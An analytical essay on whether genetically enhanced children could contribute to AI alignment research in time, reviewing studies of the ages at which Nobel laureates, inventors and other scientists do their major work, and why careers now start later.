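The children might not work on safety. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists ways enhancement could make the danger worse, though he does not believe all of them. AGI research attracts clever people who like technical puzzles, and it pays well. It also makes better use of them than alignment research does, because AGI researchers can soon see which ideas work and combine them, whereas the hardest alignment problems may not appear until an AGI exists. Regulation would benefit least, because it mostly needs patient explanation and time for politicians to understand the danger.

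Even an equal boost to both kinds of research would not help. If AGI needs 20 more years of work and alignment needs 40, doubling the speed of both cuts the times to 10 and 20 years. AGI still comes first, and it comes ten years earlier than it would have without the boost.

A commenter there estimated that several million people already have IQs above 145, and pointed out that almost none of them work on the risk from AI. They concluded that good strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If that is right, an enhanced generation would be more capable in its chosen work without having better judgement about what to work on.

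Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, replies mainly with a "reversal test", asking whether people who think more intelligence would increase the risk also think less would reduce it. Few people would say so, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best. He also argues that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones, so extra ability should favour the good ones. More capable AI researchers might see the danger for themselves, and if most of the cleverest people said that nobody should build AGI, others would find it harder to keep working on it.

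The reversal test is less decisive than it looks because, as he notes in his own list of dangers, laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction could do harm. There is also a tension with his argument about timelines, because if today's systems lack some of the ideas that AGI requires, world-class intellects are the people most likely to supply them. He grants that enhancement would probably speed up Blue research more than Red, and Blue research is the kind that a ban can't easily stop.

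The effect may depend on the size of the gains. He suggests that alignment benefits mainly from extremely able people, while AGI research can also use many people who are only somewhat more able than average. If so, the modest gains from embryo selection, which would come first, would help AGI research more than alignment.

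## When scientists do their major work

The best-known evidence on when scientists do their major work comes from people who became famous for it. In Jones's data on twentieth-century Nobel laureates and inventors, 42% of the great achievements came in the person's thirties, 30% in their forties and about 14% after 50. The remaining 14% or so came before 30. Only 7% came by the age of 26, and none before 19.

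The laureates and the inventors had very similar age distributions, although only 7% of the people appear in both lists, so the pattern is probably not a quirk of how Nobel committees choose. If an enhanced cohort followed the same distribution, it would produce about one in seven of its great achievements by 30 and a little over half by 40. This may be optimistic, because the figures pool a whole century, and achievements by people in their twenties became much rarer over that time.

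### Laureates by field and period

In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) used histories and biographies to find the year when each of the 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine up to 2008 did their prize-winning work. For work done by 1905, the mean age was between 36 and 38 in all three fields. For work done from 1985 onwards, it was 45.0 in medicine, 46.3 in chemistry and 50.3 in physics.

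Before 1905, 60% of physics laureates, 63% of medicine laureates and 69% of chemistry laureates did their prize-winning work before they were 40, and about a fifth of all laureates did it before 30. By 2000, the estimated share who did it before 40 had fallen to 19% in physics and close to zero in chemistry, though medicine showed no substantial trend. Prize-winning work before 30 had almost disappeared in all three fields. A burst of very young laureates in the 1920s and 1930s interrupted the decline in physics. These shares come from smooth curves fitted to the data, so an estimate close to zero does not rule out future prize-winning work by chemists under 40.

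The recent averages are also based on few people. The standard error for physics after 1985 is 3.2 years, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 44 to 57. An error that large means the group probably included only eight to fifteen physicists, depending on how widely their ages varied. When Jones and Weinberg start the recent period in 1980 instead, the mean drops to 48.

Individual variation is much larger than any of these trends. Differences between fields account for 2.5% of the variance in laureates' ages, and changes over time within fields for 12.3%. At least 85% remains unexplained, so knowing a laureate's field and the year of the work gives only a rough idea of their age at the time.

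### Two averages for modern physics

*The age at which Nobel Prize research is conducted* (Bjørk 2019) reports a mean age of 42.0 for recent physics laureates, eight years below Jones and Weinberg's figure. Bjørk averaged each laureate's age over all of their papers cited in the background document that the Nobel Foundation publishes with each prize. His figures cover physics prizes since 1995, chemistry prizes since 2000 and medicine prizes since 2006.

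| Field | Jones and Weinberg, work up to 1905 | Jones and Weinberg, work from 1985 | Bjørk, recent prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 (2.0) | 50.3 (3.2) | 42.0 (1.6) |
| Chemistry | 36.1 (1.6) | 46.3 (2.5) | 46.5 (1.1) |
| Medicine | 37.6 (1.5) | 45.0 (3.0) | 45.1 (1.6) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. Bjørk reports standard deviations (12.5 years for physics), and dividing them by the square root of the number of laureates gives the errors in the last column. The two methods agree closely on chemistry and medicine, but physicists are the oldest group in one column and the youngest in the next.

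One possible reason is how the studies date the work. Bjørk objects that Jones and Weinberg had to pick each laureate's most important contribution, which is a subjective choice when the prize honours many papers. He avoids this choice by treating every cited paper as equally important. This can mislead too, since a breakthrough at 35 and a follow-up at 55 average out at 45, when the person may have done nothing of note. Averaging distorts the ages less in physics than in medicine, because physics laureates have only about five cited papers each, compared with about ten in medicine. When Bjørk compared his ages with Jones and Weinberg's for the same range of years, he found no detectable difference in physics.

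The choice of prizes probably matters more. Bjørk selects prizes by the year of the award, and physicists in his data waited 23.5 years on average between their work and their prize. A physics prize from 1995 would typically honour work from about 1971, so many of his laureates did their work before Jones and Weinberg's recent period began. Jones and Weinberg select by the year of the work, and include it only if it had won by 2008. Even work from 1985 had just 23 years to win, slightly less than the average wait. Halzen sketched his neutrino detector in 1988, when he was 44, but he could not appear in their data because his prize came 18 years after the data ended.

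The recent physicists in their data are therefore those who won quickly. This could easily make them older, on average, at the time of their work than the full set of eventual winners. The Nobel committees do not give prizes to the dead, so someone who does great work at 65 has to win soon, while someone who does it at 30 can wait half a century. The 50.3 average will probably fall as physicists who waited longer win. An average somewhere in the forties is more believable for modern physicists than one of 50.

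### Two models of a career

The averages do not explain why great work comes when it does. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a formula for how much work a creative person produces t years into a career:

p(t) = c(e^(−at) − e^(−bt))

In his account, a person starts with a fixed stock of creative potential. They turn it into rough ideas at rate a and turn the rough ideas into finished work at rate b, while c sets the overall scale. Output starts at zero because nothing is finished yet, and it falls late in life because the stock runs down. Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives the time of the peak:

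t* = ln(b/a) / (b − a)

For example, if a is 0.04 a year and b is 0.05, the peak comes 22 years into the career, or at age 42 for someone who began at 20. This fits the older research that Jones summarises, including Simonton's, which put the peak in the late thirties or early forties.

The formula counts from the start of the career, so a person who starts five years later also peaks five years later. With the same constants, someone who started at 31 would peak at 53, but Jones estimates that the chance of a great achievement is highest at about 40. Either eminent innovators use up their ideas faster than these constants imply, or their creative careers begin some years before training officially ends, and both seem plausible.

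The curve is also fairly flat. Output reaches about half of its maximum five years into the career and 78% after ten years, so a cohort of researchers would produce a good deal of work long before its peak.

Simonton's curve describes how much work scientists produce over their careers, but doesn't show where in that output their best work falls. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) located the most influential paper of each of 2,887 physicists in the sequence of everything that person had published. Each of a physicist's papers was equally likely to be the most influential, whether it came first, last or in between. The same held for chemists, economists, neuroscientists and several other groups.

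Their model makes the impact of a paper the product of two numbers:

c₁₀ = Q × p

where c₁₀ is the number of citations after ten years, Q is a constant for each scientist and p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everybody. Nothing in the formula depends on age. A scientist is more likely to write their best paper during productive years, but only because they write more papers then.

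The two models can be combined. If each of a scientist's papers is equally likely to be their best, the chance that the best one falls in a given period equals the share of their papers they write in that period. On Simonton's curve with the constants above, a scientist with a 40-year career writes 14% of their papers in the first ten years and 42% in the first twenty. In a cohort of 1,000 such scientists, about 140 would write their best paper in the first ten years.

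If enhancement raised Q, it would improve all of a scientist's papers, including the first few. Enhanced children could therefore do important work early in their careers, though the timing of their best paper would still be random and it might come decades later. Suppose that each paper by an ordinary researcher has a 1% chance of being good enough to matter. The chance that at least one of their first ten papers qualifies is then about 10%. If a higher Q raised the chance per paper to 10%, the chance of at least one in the first ten would be about 65%.

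That calculation assumes Q measures ability, which is uncertain. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers another mechanism, in which scientists copy references from one another's papers and are more likely to copy a reference if its author is already highly cited. Some of what looks like constant talent could then be reputation, which a 25-year-old doesn't have. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) points out that the Q-model mainly captures differences between people rather than good and bad spells within a career, and adds periods in which a person's work is better than usual.

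The sample may also matter, because it leaves out people who gave up after a disappointing start. According to *Publish or Perish* (Yu, Marschke and colleagues, 2023), the physicists had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers in total and at least one every five years.

### Who stays in science

Yu and colleagues focused on those missing people. They analysed 5.6 million biomedical articles from 1980 to 2009 and counted each one's citations. They treated first and last authors separately because, in biomedicine, the first author usually does the research and writes the paper, while the last author runs the laboratory.

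In a simple comparison of older and younger authors, impact hardly changes with experience. It peaks 6 to 10 years after the first publication for first authors and 11 to 15 years after it for last authors, but the peak exceeds the level of the most senior group by only about 12% or 13% of the average. When Yu and colleagues instead compared each scientist's work at different times, citations fell throughout the career. In this comparison, articles by the least experienced first authors received 19 more citations than articles by the most experienced, or 65% of the average article's 29.5. For last authors, the gap was 14 citations, or 48%.

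The two comparisons differ because the less cited scientists leave early. Suppose half of all beginners write papers that get 40 citations each and the other half write papers that get 20, for an average of 30. Later, the less cited half have left, and those who remain write papers that get only 30. The average is still 30, so it doesn't show their decline.

Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* (2022) summarises the result as a fall of a half to two-thirds over a career. This somewhat overstates the fall, though it is still large. The percentages measure the gap relative to the average article, and early articles do better than average, so the fall from a scientist's own early level must be smaller. Yu and colleagues also found that older authors used fewer new concepts and cited older references from a narrower range of fields.

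Scientists' best work hardly changed, however. The number of papers they published peaked 21 to 25 years after their first. Writing more papers gives a scientist more chances to write an excellent one, which can roughly offset a lower average quality. This partly reconciles the study with the random-timing rule, but if citations per paper really fall throughout a career, an early paper is still more likely than a late one to be the best. Sinatra and colleagues studied mainly physicists who had stayed in research, and biomedicine may be different.

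Citations may also fall for reasons other than declining ability. A young scientist works under someone who has already succeeded, whereas a senior one supervises many beginners, some of whom are not very good. Yu and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing last authors who worked with the same first authors, and by controlling for how many papers a person co-wrote. The decline remained, but they do not claim that it shows a loss of cognitive ability.

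### Disruption and recombination

Citation counts don't distinguish between kinds of influence. In "Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation", published in *Science* in May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans try to separate two kinds, disruption and novelty. A disruptive paper replaces older ideas, so later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. A novel paper, in their sense, connects ideas that nobody had connected before.

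*New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020 and had at least three publications each. As their academic age rose, their work became less disruptive and more novel. Their references also got older, by about a month for every year of their careers. According to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service, the paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared two years before that scientist's own first publication. Wu interprets the findings to mean that older people are "creative differently", since they know more things that they can combine.

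In an early version of the study, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), which used a different sample, the average reference was eight years old at the start of a career and twelve years old after 40 years. The increase was slower among people who worked with younger colleagues, moved to a new institution or took up new topics.

The claim about disruption depends on an index that compares three groups of later papers:

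D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ the number that cite both, and nₖ the number that cite only the references. D is 1 only if the paper is cited and no later paper cites any of its references. It is negative if more papers cite both the paper and its references than cite the paper alone.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that the index measures citing habits. A paper can score 0.33 when only three later papers cite it or its sources, if two cite it alone and the third cites both. They also recalculated the comparison between countries that Cui and colleagues had used to show that younger scientific workforces are more disruptive. Iraq and Nigeria scored highest, with about 56% of their papers having a positive index. China, which Cui and colleagues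 had given as an example of a young and disruptive country, came 66th with 26.9%. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that small research systems may score highly for reasons such as a preference for local references.

This problem weakens the case for using the index to rank countries. It matters less for the central result, which compares the same scientists at different ages, using 64,385 people with careers of at least 40 years. Their chance of writing a paper among the most disruptive 10% fell sharply with academic age in every field. A physicist's habit of citing local work, if there is one, is unlikely to explain that decline.

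However, older scientists' disruption scores could fall if they prefer older and better-known references, because many later papers will cite those references anyway, which raises nₖ. A paper with nᵢ = 10, nⱼ = 5 and nₖ = 5 scores 0.25. If replacing a little-known reference with a classic raises nₖ to 85, the score drops to 0.05, although the paper's ideas are just as original. The drift towards older references that Cui and colleagues found might therefore produce part of the decline in disruption by itself. Following people for 40 years also means comparing papers from decades with different citation practices, so the result depends on how well one corrects for publication date.

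*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examined the effect of age using several citation measures. All of them fell as academic age rose, and those based on disruption had the strongest association with age. Some decline seems real, or at least does not depend on one formula, but its size depends a great deal on the measure.

### Scientists who change fields

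The decline also varies between people. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how quickly scientists move into new fields as they publish. They fitted the relation

F ∝ N^β

where F is the number of fields a person has worked in and N the number of papers so far. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72, so his number of fields grew by about 65% each time his output doubled. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi β is 0.23, and the growth about 17%.

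Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the quarter who changed fields most (those with the highest β) were more likely to write highly disruptive papers at every career stage than the quarter who changed least. Late in their careers, they were about as likely to write such papers as the specialists had been at the start. They also published considerably fewer papers. The disruptive share fell over time in every group, so what is described in the abstract as sustained innovation was a slower decline among those who changed fields.

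Lin and Wu also worked on the *Science* study and used the same disputed index here, so this result is not independent confirmation. It also doesn't show that changing fields keeps a scientist original. Unusually original people may change fields more often because they get bored more easily or find it easier to get a post in a new field.

### Early disruption and great work near 40

It sounds contradictory that scientists are most disruptive at the start of their careers and yet do their greatest work near 40. Much of the contradiction disappears once one distinguishes the chance per paper from the chance per year. If a scientist writes n papers a year and each has a chance q of being a major one, the expected number of major papers in a year is

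M = n × q

Suppose a beginner writes one paper a year, with a 2% chance that it is a major one. By the tenth year they write three a year, each with a 1.5% chance, and by the thirtieth they still write three, each with a 0.5% chance. The expected number of major papers per year rises from 0.02 to 0.045, then falls to 0.015. A major paper is therefore most likely in the middle of the career, even though the chance per paper falls throughout. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in biomedicine, where output rises for two decades while citations per paper decline.

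The two findings also use different starting points. In the *Science* study, "early" means soon after a scientist's first publication. Yu and colleagues take 25 as a typical age for first publication, so the tenth year of publishing comes at 35. A good deal of "early-career" work therefore comes from people in their thirties, the decade with the largest share of the great achievements Jones studied.

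Great work need not be disruptive. Someone may win a prize for connecting two lines of research, or for spending 20 years proving an idea right, and experience helps with both. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) mentions earlier research by Wray, who found that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate number of significant discoveries. If alignment needs someone to throw out the current approach, the evidence on disruption favours people in their twenties and early thirties, but someone who can combine ideas from several fields may have to be older.

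### Ordinary useful research

The ages from prizes all come from extremely rare successes. They exclude scientists of the same age who tried and failed, so we can't use them to estimate the chance that a 30-year-old will succeed. They also exclude the laureates' other work. A chemist who won for work she did at 46 may have published useful results for 20 years before that, but Jones and Weinberg's data include her only at age 46. There is also no Nobel Prize for mathematics or computer science, which are closer to alignment research than chemistry and medicine are.

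A research field also needs people to test ideas, find errors and build tools. If enhanced people could help by doing this work well, 40 is much too late an age to assume they would start contributing. In biomedicine, Yu and colleagues compared papers by the same person and found that first authors who had never published before wrote the most cited papers of their careers.

A senior scientist had usually chosen the problem for those beginners, paid for the laboratory and supervised the work, and this help contributed a lot to their first papers. An enhanced cohort could probably do useful research in its mid-twenties with similar help. But the first cohort would have only unenhanced supervisors, who may not know which problems to assign if Benson-Tilsen is right that nobody today knows how to make real progress on alignment.

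## Why first contributions come later than they did a century ago

At the start of the twentieth century, about a fifth of Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work before they were 30, and by its end almost none did. If scientists start later because they have more to learn, enhanced children would have more to learn too, but if the cause is how universities and funding agencies organise careers, someone could organise the children's careers differently. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones tried to separate the possible causes.

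### An older population or a later start

Over the century, the mean age at great achievement rose by 5.8 years for laureates and 4.9 for inventors. When Jones adjusts for field and country of birth, the rise is about 8 years for both groups. The unadjusted rise is smaller because science shifted over the same period towards fields and countries where people do great work young.

An ageing population could explain some of this rise, so Jones weights each age by its share of the population. Because he takes these shares from the US census, his main estimates cover only the 294 innovators born in America. The results are similar whether he counts the whole population, people in work, or only scientists and engineers.

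As before, the chances at each age are the product of L₁, the rising curve for the start of the career, and L₂, the falling one for later life. To find out which of them has changed, Jones lets both move over time. The mean start μ in L₁ becomes μ₀ + μ₁t, where t is the number of centuries since 1900, and the later curve is

L₂(a, t) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − θ₀ − θ₁t)/ρ))

The age at which a trained person's potential has fallen to half was θ₀ in 1900 and rises by θ₁ per century. The constant ρ sets how gradual the decline is, and ω sets how gradual the start is. Jones chooses the values that make the ages in his data most probable. If the ageing population explained the whole shift in ages, μ₁ and θ₁ would both be close to zero. Better health or a growing value of experience would raise θ₁, and a later start would raise μ₁.

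In his results, eminent innovators start contributing later than they used to, but their productivity still declines at the same age, so they have fewer productive years.

| Sample | People | Start in 1900 | Rise per century | Implied start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-born, all | 294 | 24.0 | 7.8 (3.2) | 31.8 |
| American-born laureates | 181 | 22.8 | 10.3 (4.6) | 33.1 |
| American-born inventors | 127 | 22.6 | 8.9 (5.2) | 31.5 |
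| All nationalities | 738 | 25.8 | 5.3 (2.0) | 31.1 |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. Jones's round figures of 23 and 31 make the rise look much more certain than it is, since the 95% interval for the main estimate runs from about 1.4 to 14 years per century. The lack of any gain in later life is also uncertain. When Jones also lets the spread of each curve change over time, the estimate of θ₁ is one year per century with a standard error of four, so experienced innovators may have gained a little.

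Jones puts the peak at about 30 in 1900 and nearly 40 in 2000. With his main estimates, L₁ × L₂ reaches its maximum at ages that are closer together, about 31½ and 37½. The peak moves less than the start because the falling curve, L₂, stays in place. Neither pair of ages is precise, partly because Jones requires L₂ to be above 0.9 at age 30 and his main estimates lie at that limit.

Jones separates the causes of the trend by changing one at a time. If the population's age structure stays as it was in 1950, the shift in the productivity curves raises the mean age at achievement by about five years. If the curves stay as they were in 1950, the ageing population raises it by about three. The shift in productivity therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the eight-year trend. Population ageing, which accounts for the other 40%, would not delay an enhanced cohort, since having more old people in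 a country doesn't make its young people start later. The loss of early years does reduce what each person can contribute, and Jones estimates that lifetime innovation potential fell by 30% over the century.

### How many have started by 25

How many people start well before the mean depends on ω. In the main estimate it is 2.40, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.4 years. Putting an age of 25 and a mean of 31 into the rising curve gives

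L₁(25) = 1 / (1 + e^(6/2.40)) ≈ 0.08

In 2000, 6–8% of potential great innovators had started by age 25, compared with 60–70% in 1900. About 1% had started by 20 in 2000, and about a fifth by 28. The 6% figure uses the unrounded mean of 31.8.

In an enhanced cohort of 1,000 people with the same spread, 60 to 80 would be ready for original work at 25. That might be enough if alignment needs a few exceptional ideas, but not if it needs hundreds of researchers. These figures depend heavily on the logistic shape Jones chose for the curve. His data can hardly test that shape for people in their early twenties, because so few recent achievements came from people that young.

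### Testing whether training causes the delay

Laureates' age at finishing their degrees has risen by about four years per century, as we would expect if longer training delays the start of their careers. That is only half the rise in the age at which their careers start, but the estimates are imprecise enough that the two trends might not differ. Degree dates also don't account for learning on the job or postdoctoral posts, the temporary research jobs that many scientists take after the doctorate. Within each field, the age at doctorate and the age at great achievement have tended to rise and fall together, most noticeably in physics, where both fell in the early twentieth century.

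Two trends can move together without one causing the other, so Jones looked for an accidental interruption to training and used the two world wars. Future laureates who had a first degree but no doctorate in 1914 or 1939 should resemble those who reached that stage in other years, except that a war interrupted their training.

| Extra years for future laureates between degrees | First World War (10 people) | Second World War (66 people) |
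|---|---|---|
| Age at doctorate | 1.9 (1.1) | 2.0 (0.5) |
| Age at great achievement | 0.3 (2.8) | 2.7 (1.2) |

Both wars delayed doctorates by about two years, and the Second World War delayed great work by two to three. The First World War seems to have had little effect on great work, but that estimate is based on only ten people, and its error is so large that the true delay could easily have been the same. Jones also reports that people who lived through either war between the ages of 20 and 25 were less likely to innovate between 25 and 30, even though the war was over.

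War continued to delay scientists' work after it ended, apparently because they had to make up the training they had missed. This suggests that reaching a certain age is not enough to make people capable of great work. That is moderately good news for enhanced children, because training can begin earlier or go faster.

The wars do not show, however, whether people needed the knowledge gained in training or only the qualification. A physicist who left the army in 1945 without a doctorate lacked both some knowledge of physics and the degree that universities expect. A rule requiring a doctorate for research posts would have caused the same delay by itself.

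### The burden of knowledge

Jones's own explanation is the burden of knowledge. If researchers have to know A, B and C to solve problem D, the next generation has to learn all four before it can attack the problem after that. *As Science Evolves* expresses the idea as a ratio. If a person has time to learn Q of the N existing papers, the share they can know is Q/N, which halves each time N doubles. If the literature grew by 4% a year, that would take about 18 years. The ratio overstates the difficulty, because nobody needs most of those papers and textbooks condense many of the others.

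People can respond by training for longer or by learning a narrower subject. Jones writes

E = b × D

where E is the time a person spends in training, b is the breadth of their expertise and D is the distance to the frontier of knowledge. Longer training proves little by itself, since people might stay in education for many reasons. But if they train for longer and still end up narrower, D must have grown. If E rises by 10% while b falls by 10%, for example, D has risen by 22%.

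In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, Jones (2008) examined US patents from 1975 to 1999. He found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors, who were not a random sample, and focused on those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35. Their average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, close to the trend for great innovators. Solo inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between consecutive patents, and the average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33.

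The microprocessor is his example of why narrow experts need teams. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he may have been the only person in the world who could build it.

The patents also show that inventors start hardly any later in fields that build on more earlier work. This doesn't fit the simple version of the theory, in which more knowledge means a later start. Jones measured a field's depth by counting the patents that each patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Inventors in deeper fields work in larger teams and specialise more, but the average age at first patent is about 29 in 31 of 36 fields, including both furniture and nuclear technology. The restriction to ages 25–35 pushes these averages together, although Jones says that other age ranges give the same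 result.

He explains the uniform age by how people choose a field. If one field took ten more years to enter and paid no better, few people would enter it. People therefore train for about the same time in every field, and those in fields with more knowledge to absorb learn a narrower part of their subject. Training lengthens in all fields over time because a growing economy makes inventions more valuable, which makes more education worthwhile. His explanation is coherent, but people who design chairs and people who design reactors might start at the same age simply because they all go through the same universities.

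In the 2005 version of *Age and Great Invention*, Jones also compared innovators with athletes, who have no growing body of theory to learn. The ages at which people broke world records in athletics or won baseball's most valuable player award showed no upward trend. This is weak support for his explanation, because none of these athletes was over 40 at the time, so an ageing population could have raised the average age of innovators without affecting that of the athletes.

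### Credentials, grants and junior posts

Westover (2026), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation*, offers a rival explanation based on the work of the sociologist Randall Collins. As more people earn doctorates, the degree no longer sets anyone apart, so employers begin to ask for postdoctoral experience and publications too. Careers then start later even if nobody needs to know more. Westover's article is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed, but it makes the good point that in many fields American doctorates take considerably longer than European ones, though both lead to the same research frontier. Jones likewise found large differences between countries in the age at which laureates finished their degrees.

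American doctorates have also become shorter since 1994, which is hard to explain if the amount of knowledge sets their length. *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, from NCSES, the US government's centre for science statistics, gives the median time from a first degree to a doctorate. In science and engineering, it rose from 7.3 years in 1974 to 9.3 in 1994, then fell to 8.0 by 2014 and was still 8.0 in 2024. In the physical sciences, it was 6.6 years in 1974 and 6.7 in 2024. Physicists and chemists have surely discovered a great deal in those 50 years, so students must be learning it faster, learning a smaller part of it, or leaving more of it until after the doctorate.

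The median age at doctorate in science and engineering has also fallen, from 31.8 in 2003 (Hoffer and Welch) to 30.7 in 2024 (NCSES, *Median age and age distribution of research doctorate recipients*). The 2024 figure includes the health sciences, where students are older, so the like-for-like fall is probably somewhat larger. Still, only 0.9% of people who received a science or engineering doctorate in 2024 were 25 or younger, and even in mathematics and computing the share was 1.5%.

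Biomedical scientists then wait about another ten years for their first major grant. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, considers scientists independent once they win a grant called the R01 or one of a few similar awards. NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) reports a median age of 42 at the first such award. The median rose substantially in the 1990s and 2000s but has hardly changed since 2021.

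| US milestone | Median age |
|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics and statistics, 2024 | 29.3 |
| Doctorate in science and engineering, 2024 | 30.7 |
| Doctorate in computing, 2024 | 30.8 |
| First NIH award of type DP5, 2025 | 34 |
| First NIH award of type DP2, 2025 | 37 |
| First major NIH grant, scientists with a PhD, 2025 | 41 |
| First major NIH grant, everyone, 2025 | 42 |

Most of these scientists spend the ten years doing research in somebody else's laboratory, so they make their first contributions long before their first grant, which marks the age at which they can choose their own projects. NIH aims the DP5 and DP2 awards at people early in their careers, and the winners show that some scientists can lead their own research years before the usual age. But they are a select group, and only 12 people received a DP5 as their first major award in 2025.

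Competition for money can also delay independence. Yirka (2017), in *NIH initiatives to overcome age bias in grant offerings*, reports on a study which found that the median age of R01 holders had risen from 40 to 50, and that of the youngest 5% from 32 to 37. The success rate for applicants within ten years of their graduate degree fell from 26% in 2024 to 19% in 2025, according to *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a notice from AONL, an American nursing organisation. One likely cause was a new policy that made NIH pay for multi-year grants up front. Established scientists' chances fell by just as much, so the problem was a shortage of money rather than a bias against the young. The fall was also unrelated to how much biology scientists need to know.

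Jones doubts that much of the trend comes from scientists training longer to earn the reputation that grants require, because economics laureates have also become older and economists rarely need large grants. Team science could also raise the age at recognised achievement without anyone starting later, since a 27-year-old may have the idea while the prize goes to the 50-year-old who runs the laboratory. Older scientists should then look more productive than their predecessors did, but Jones found no clear sign of this.

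Both explanations are probably partly true. Credential inflation could delay careers, but it doesn't explain why inventors who work alone have become more specialized. The burden of knowledge does explain that, but it doesn't easily account for doctorates that became shorter while science kept growing.

### What would hold back an enhanced child

Credential and grant requirements would delay enhanced children only if nobody made an exception for them. Theoretical work on alignment needs little equipment, and donors who had paid to develop the enhancement technique could also pay 22-year-olds without doctorates to do research. This funding could also spare them the years in postdoctoral posts waiting for a permanent job. Team science would be harder to avoid, because an enhanced specialist would need colleagues who knew the other parts of the problem, as Hoff needed Faggin, unless greater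 ability let one person master several parts.

No donor can excuse the children from learning. In the 2005 version, Jones notes that people differ in how quickly they educate themselves, and enhanced children would presumably be quick. It may seem obvious that quick learners would start research early, but Jones's own model of training shows that they might not. He supposes that a researcher trains until the age E that maximises their lifetime contribution:

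f(E) × ∫ g(a) da, integrated from age E to age Z

where f(E) is how productive the training makes them, g(a) is their potential at age a for all other reasons, such as health and natural ability, and Z is the age at which they stop. At the best choice of E,

f′(E) / f(E) = g(E) / ∫ g(a) da

The left side is the proportion by which another year of training would raise their productivity, and the right side is the proportion of their remaining potential that the year would use up. Someone with 30 equally good years left uses up a thirtieth of them by studying for one more, so the extra year is worthwhile if it makes them at least 3.3% more productive.

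If people can't contribute until they have learned a fixed amount, a child who learns twice as fast should start contributing after half as much training. But suppose productivity grows smoothly with knowledge, for instance as f(E) = (sE)^k, where s is the speed of learning and k is a constant. The left side of the condition is then k/E, which doesn't depend on s, so the fast learner trains for exactly as long as the slow one and ends up knowing more. Something like this may already happen among inventors, who start at about the same age however much there is to know in their field.

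An enhanced person who expected transformative AI soon would have a reason to start research earlier than this. If they had only ten useful years left, another year of training would use up a tenth of that time, so it would have to make them at least 10% more productive to be worthwhile. Someone with a full career ahead would therefore benefit from longer training than someone facing such a deadline.

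### Extending the trend to 2060

If the start of the career kept rising in a straight line at the rate in Jones's main estimate, the mean in 2060 would be

24.0 + 7.76 × 1.6 ≈ 36

A child born in 2030 would be only 30 in 2060, still below the trend line for age at first research. The line would keep rising as the child aged, and the child would reach it at about 37, in 2067. That is six years later than if the child started research at 31, in 2061.

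There are two reasons to doubt this extrapolation. Even if the estimate for 2000 is exactly right, the 95% interval for the slope puts the age in 2060 anywhere from about 33 to 40. Jones's data end around 2000, and more recent figures for doctorates and NIH grants show no continuing rise. But those figures describe ordinary scientists, and prizes come so late that nobody will know for decades when today's great innovators started.

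People who start at 36 would have only about half the lifetime potential of innovators in 1900, if the decline later in life still comes at the age Jones estimated. As training takes up more of a career, people have a stronger reason to specialise instead of training for even longer. A scientific revolution that made much of the old knowledge unnecessary could also lower the starting age.

The effect of AI tools is harder to predict. A system that can explain a difficult paper and answer every follow-up question might make learning much faster. If specialist training runs from 18 to 31 and AI lets people learn 25% faster, the 13 years become about 10½, and research starts at 28 or 29. Researchers might also skip whole subjects if they could rely on AI for them. But the same tools would help working scientists make discoveries faster, which would give the next generation more to learn. The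 tools might also take over the routine jobs from which beginners learn, such as writing code and checking results.

Faster learning through AI would help the case for enhanced children less than it may seem. AI that could remove most of the burden of knowledge would have to understand the research well enough to do a good part of it. Such AI could easily shorten the children's training by fewer years than it brought forward the date by which they would need to contribute.

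## Whether enhanced people could start sooner

Jones estimates that eminent innovators now start at about 31 on average. The estimate comes from people who had no genetic enhancement, but most of them were probably very able to begin with, since they had won a Nobel Prize or invented something that historians of technology list. Enhanced children will therefore start much sooner only if even higher ability shortens the wait, or if AI safety is a field in which people can do good work young.

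### Following able children forward

Stories about prodigies suggest that greater ability lets people do major work sooner. Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar was 19 when he studied white dwarfs, the dense remnants of burnt-out stars, and according to Discover this work won him the 1983 Nobel Prize. Nobody in Jones's data was younger. According to *The Science of Career*, Enrico Fermi and Eugene Wigner made their defining discoveries at 25, and Niels Bohr made his at 28. The paper also mentions Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin at 47, and John Fenn, who was 67 when he began the work that won him a chemistry prize.

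Lists like these include only people who succeeded. They leave out a child who did university mathematics at 12 and became a tax lawyer, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a prodigy is to start research early, or to start at all. Estimating that requires a study that selects prodigies as children and follows them into adulthood.

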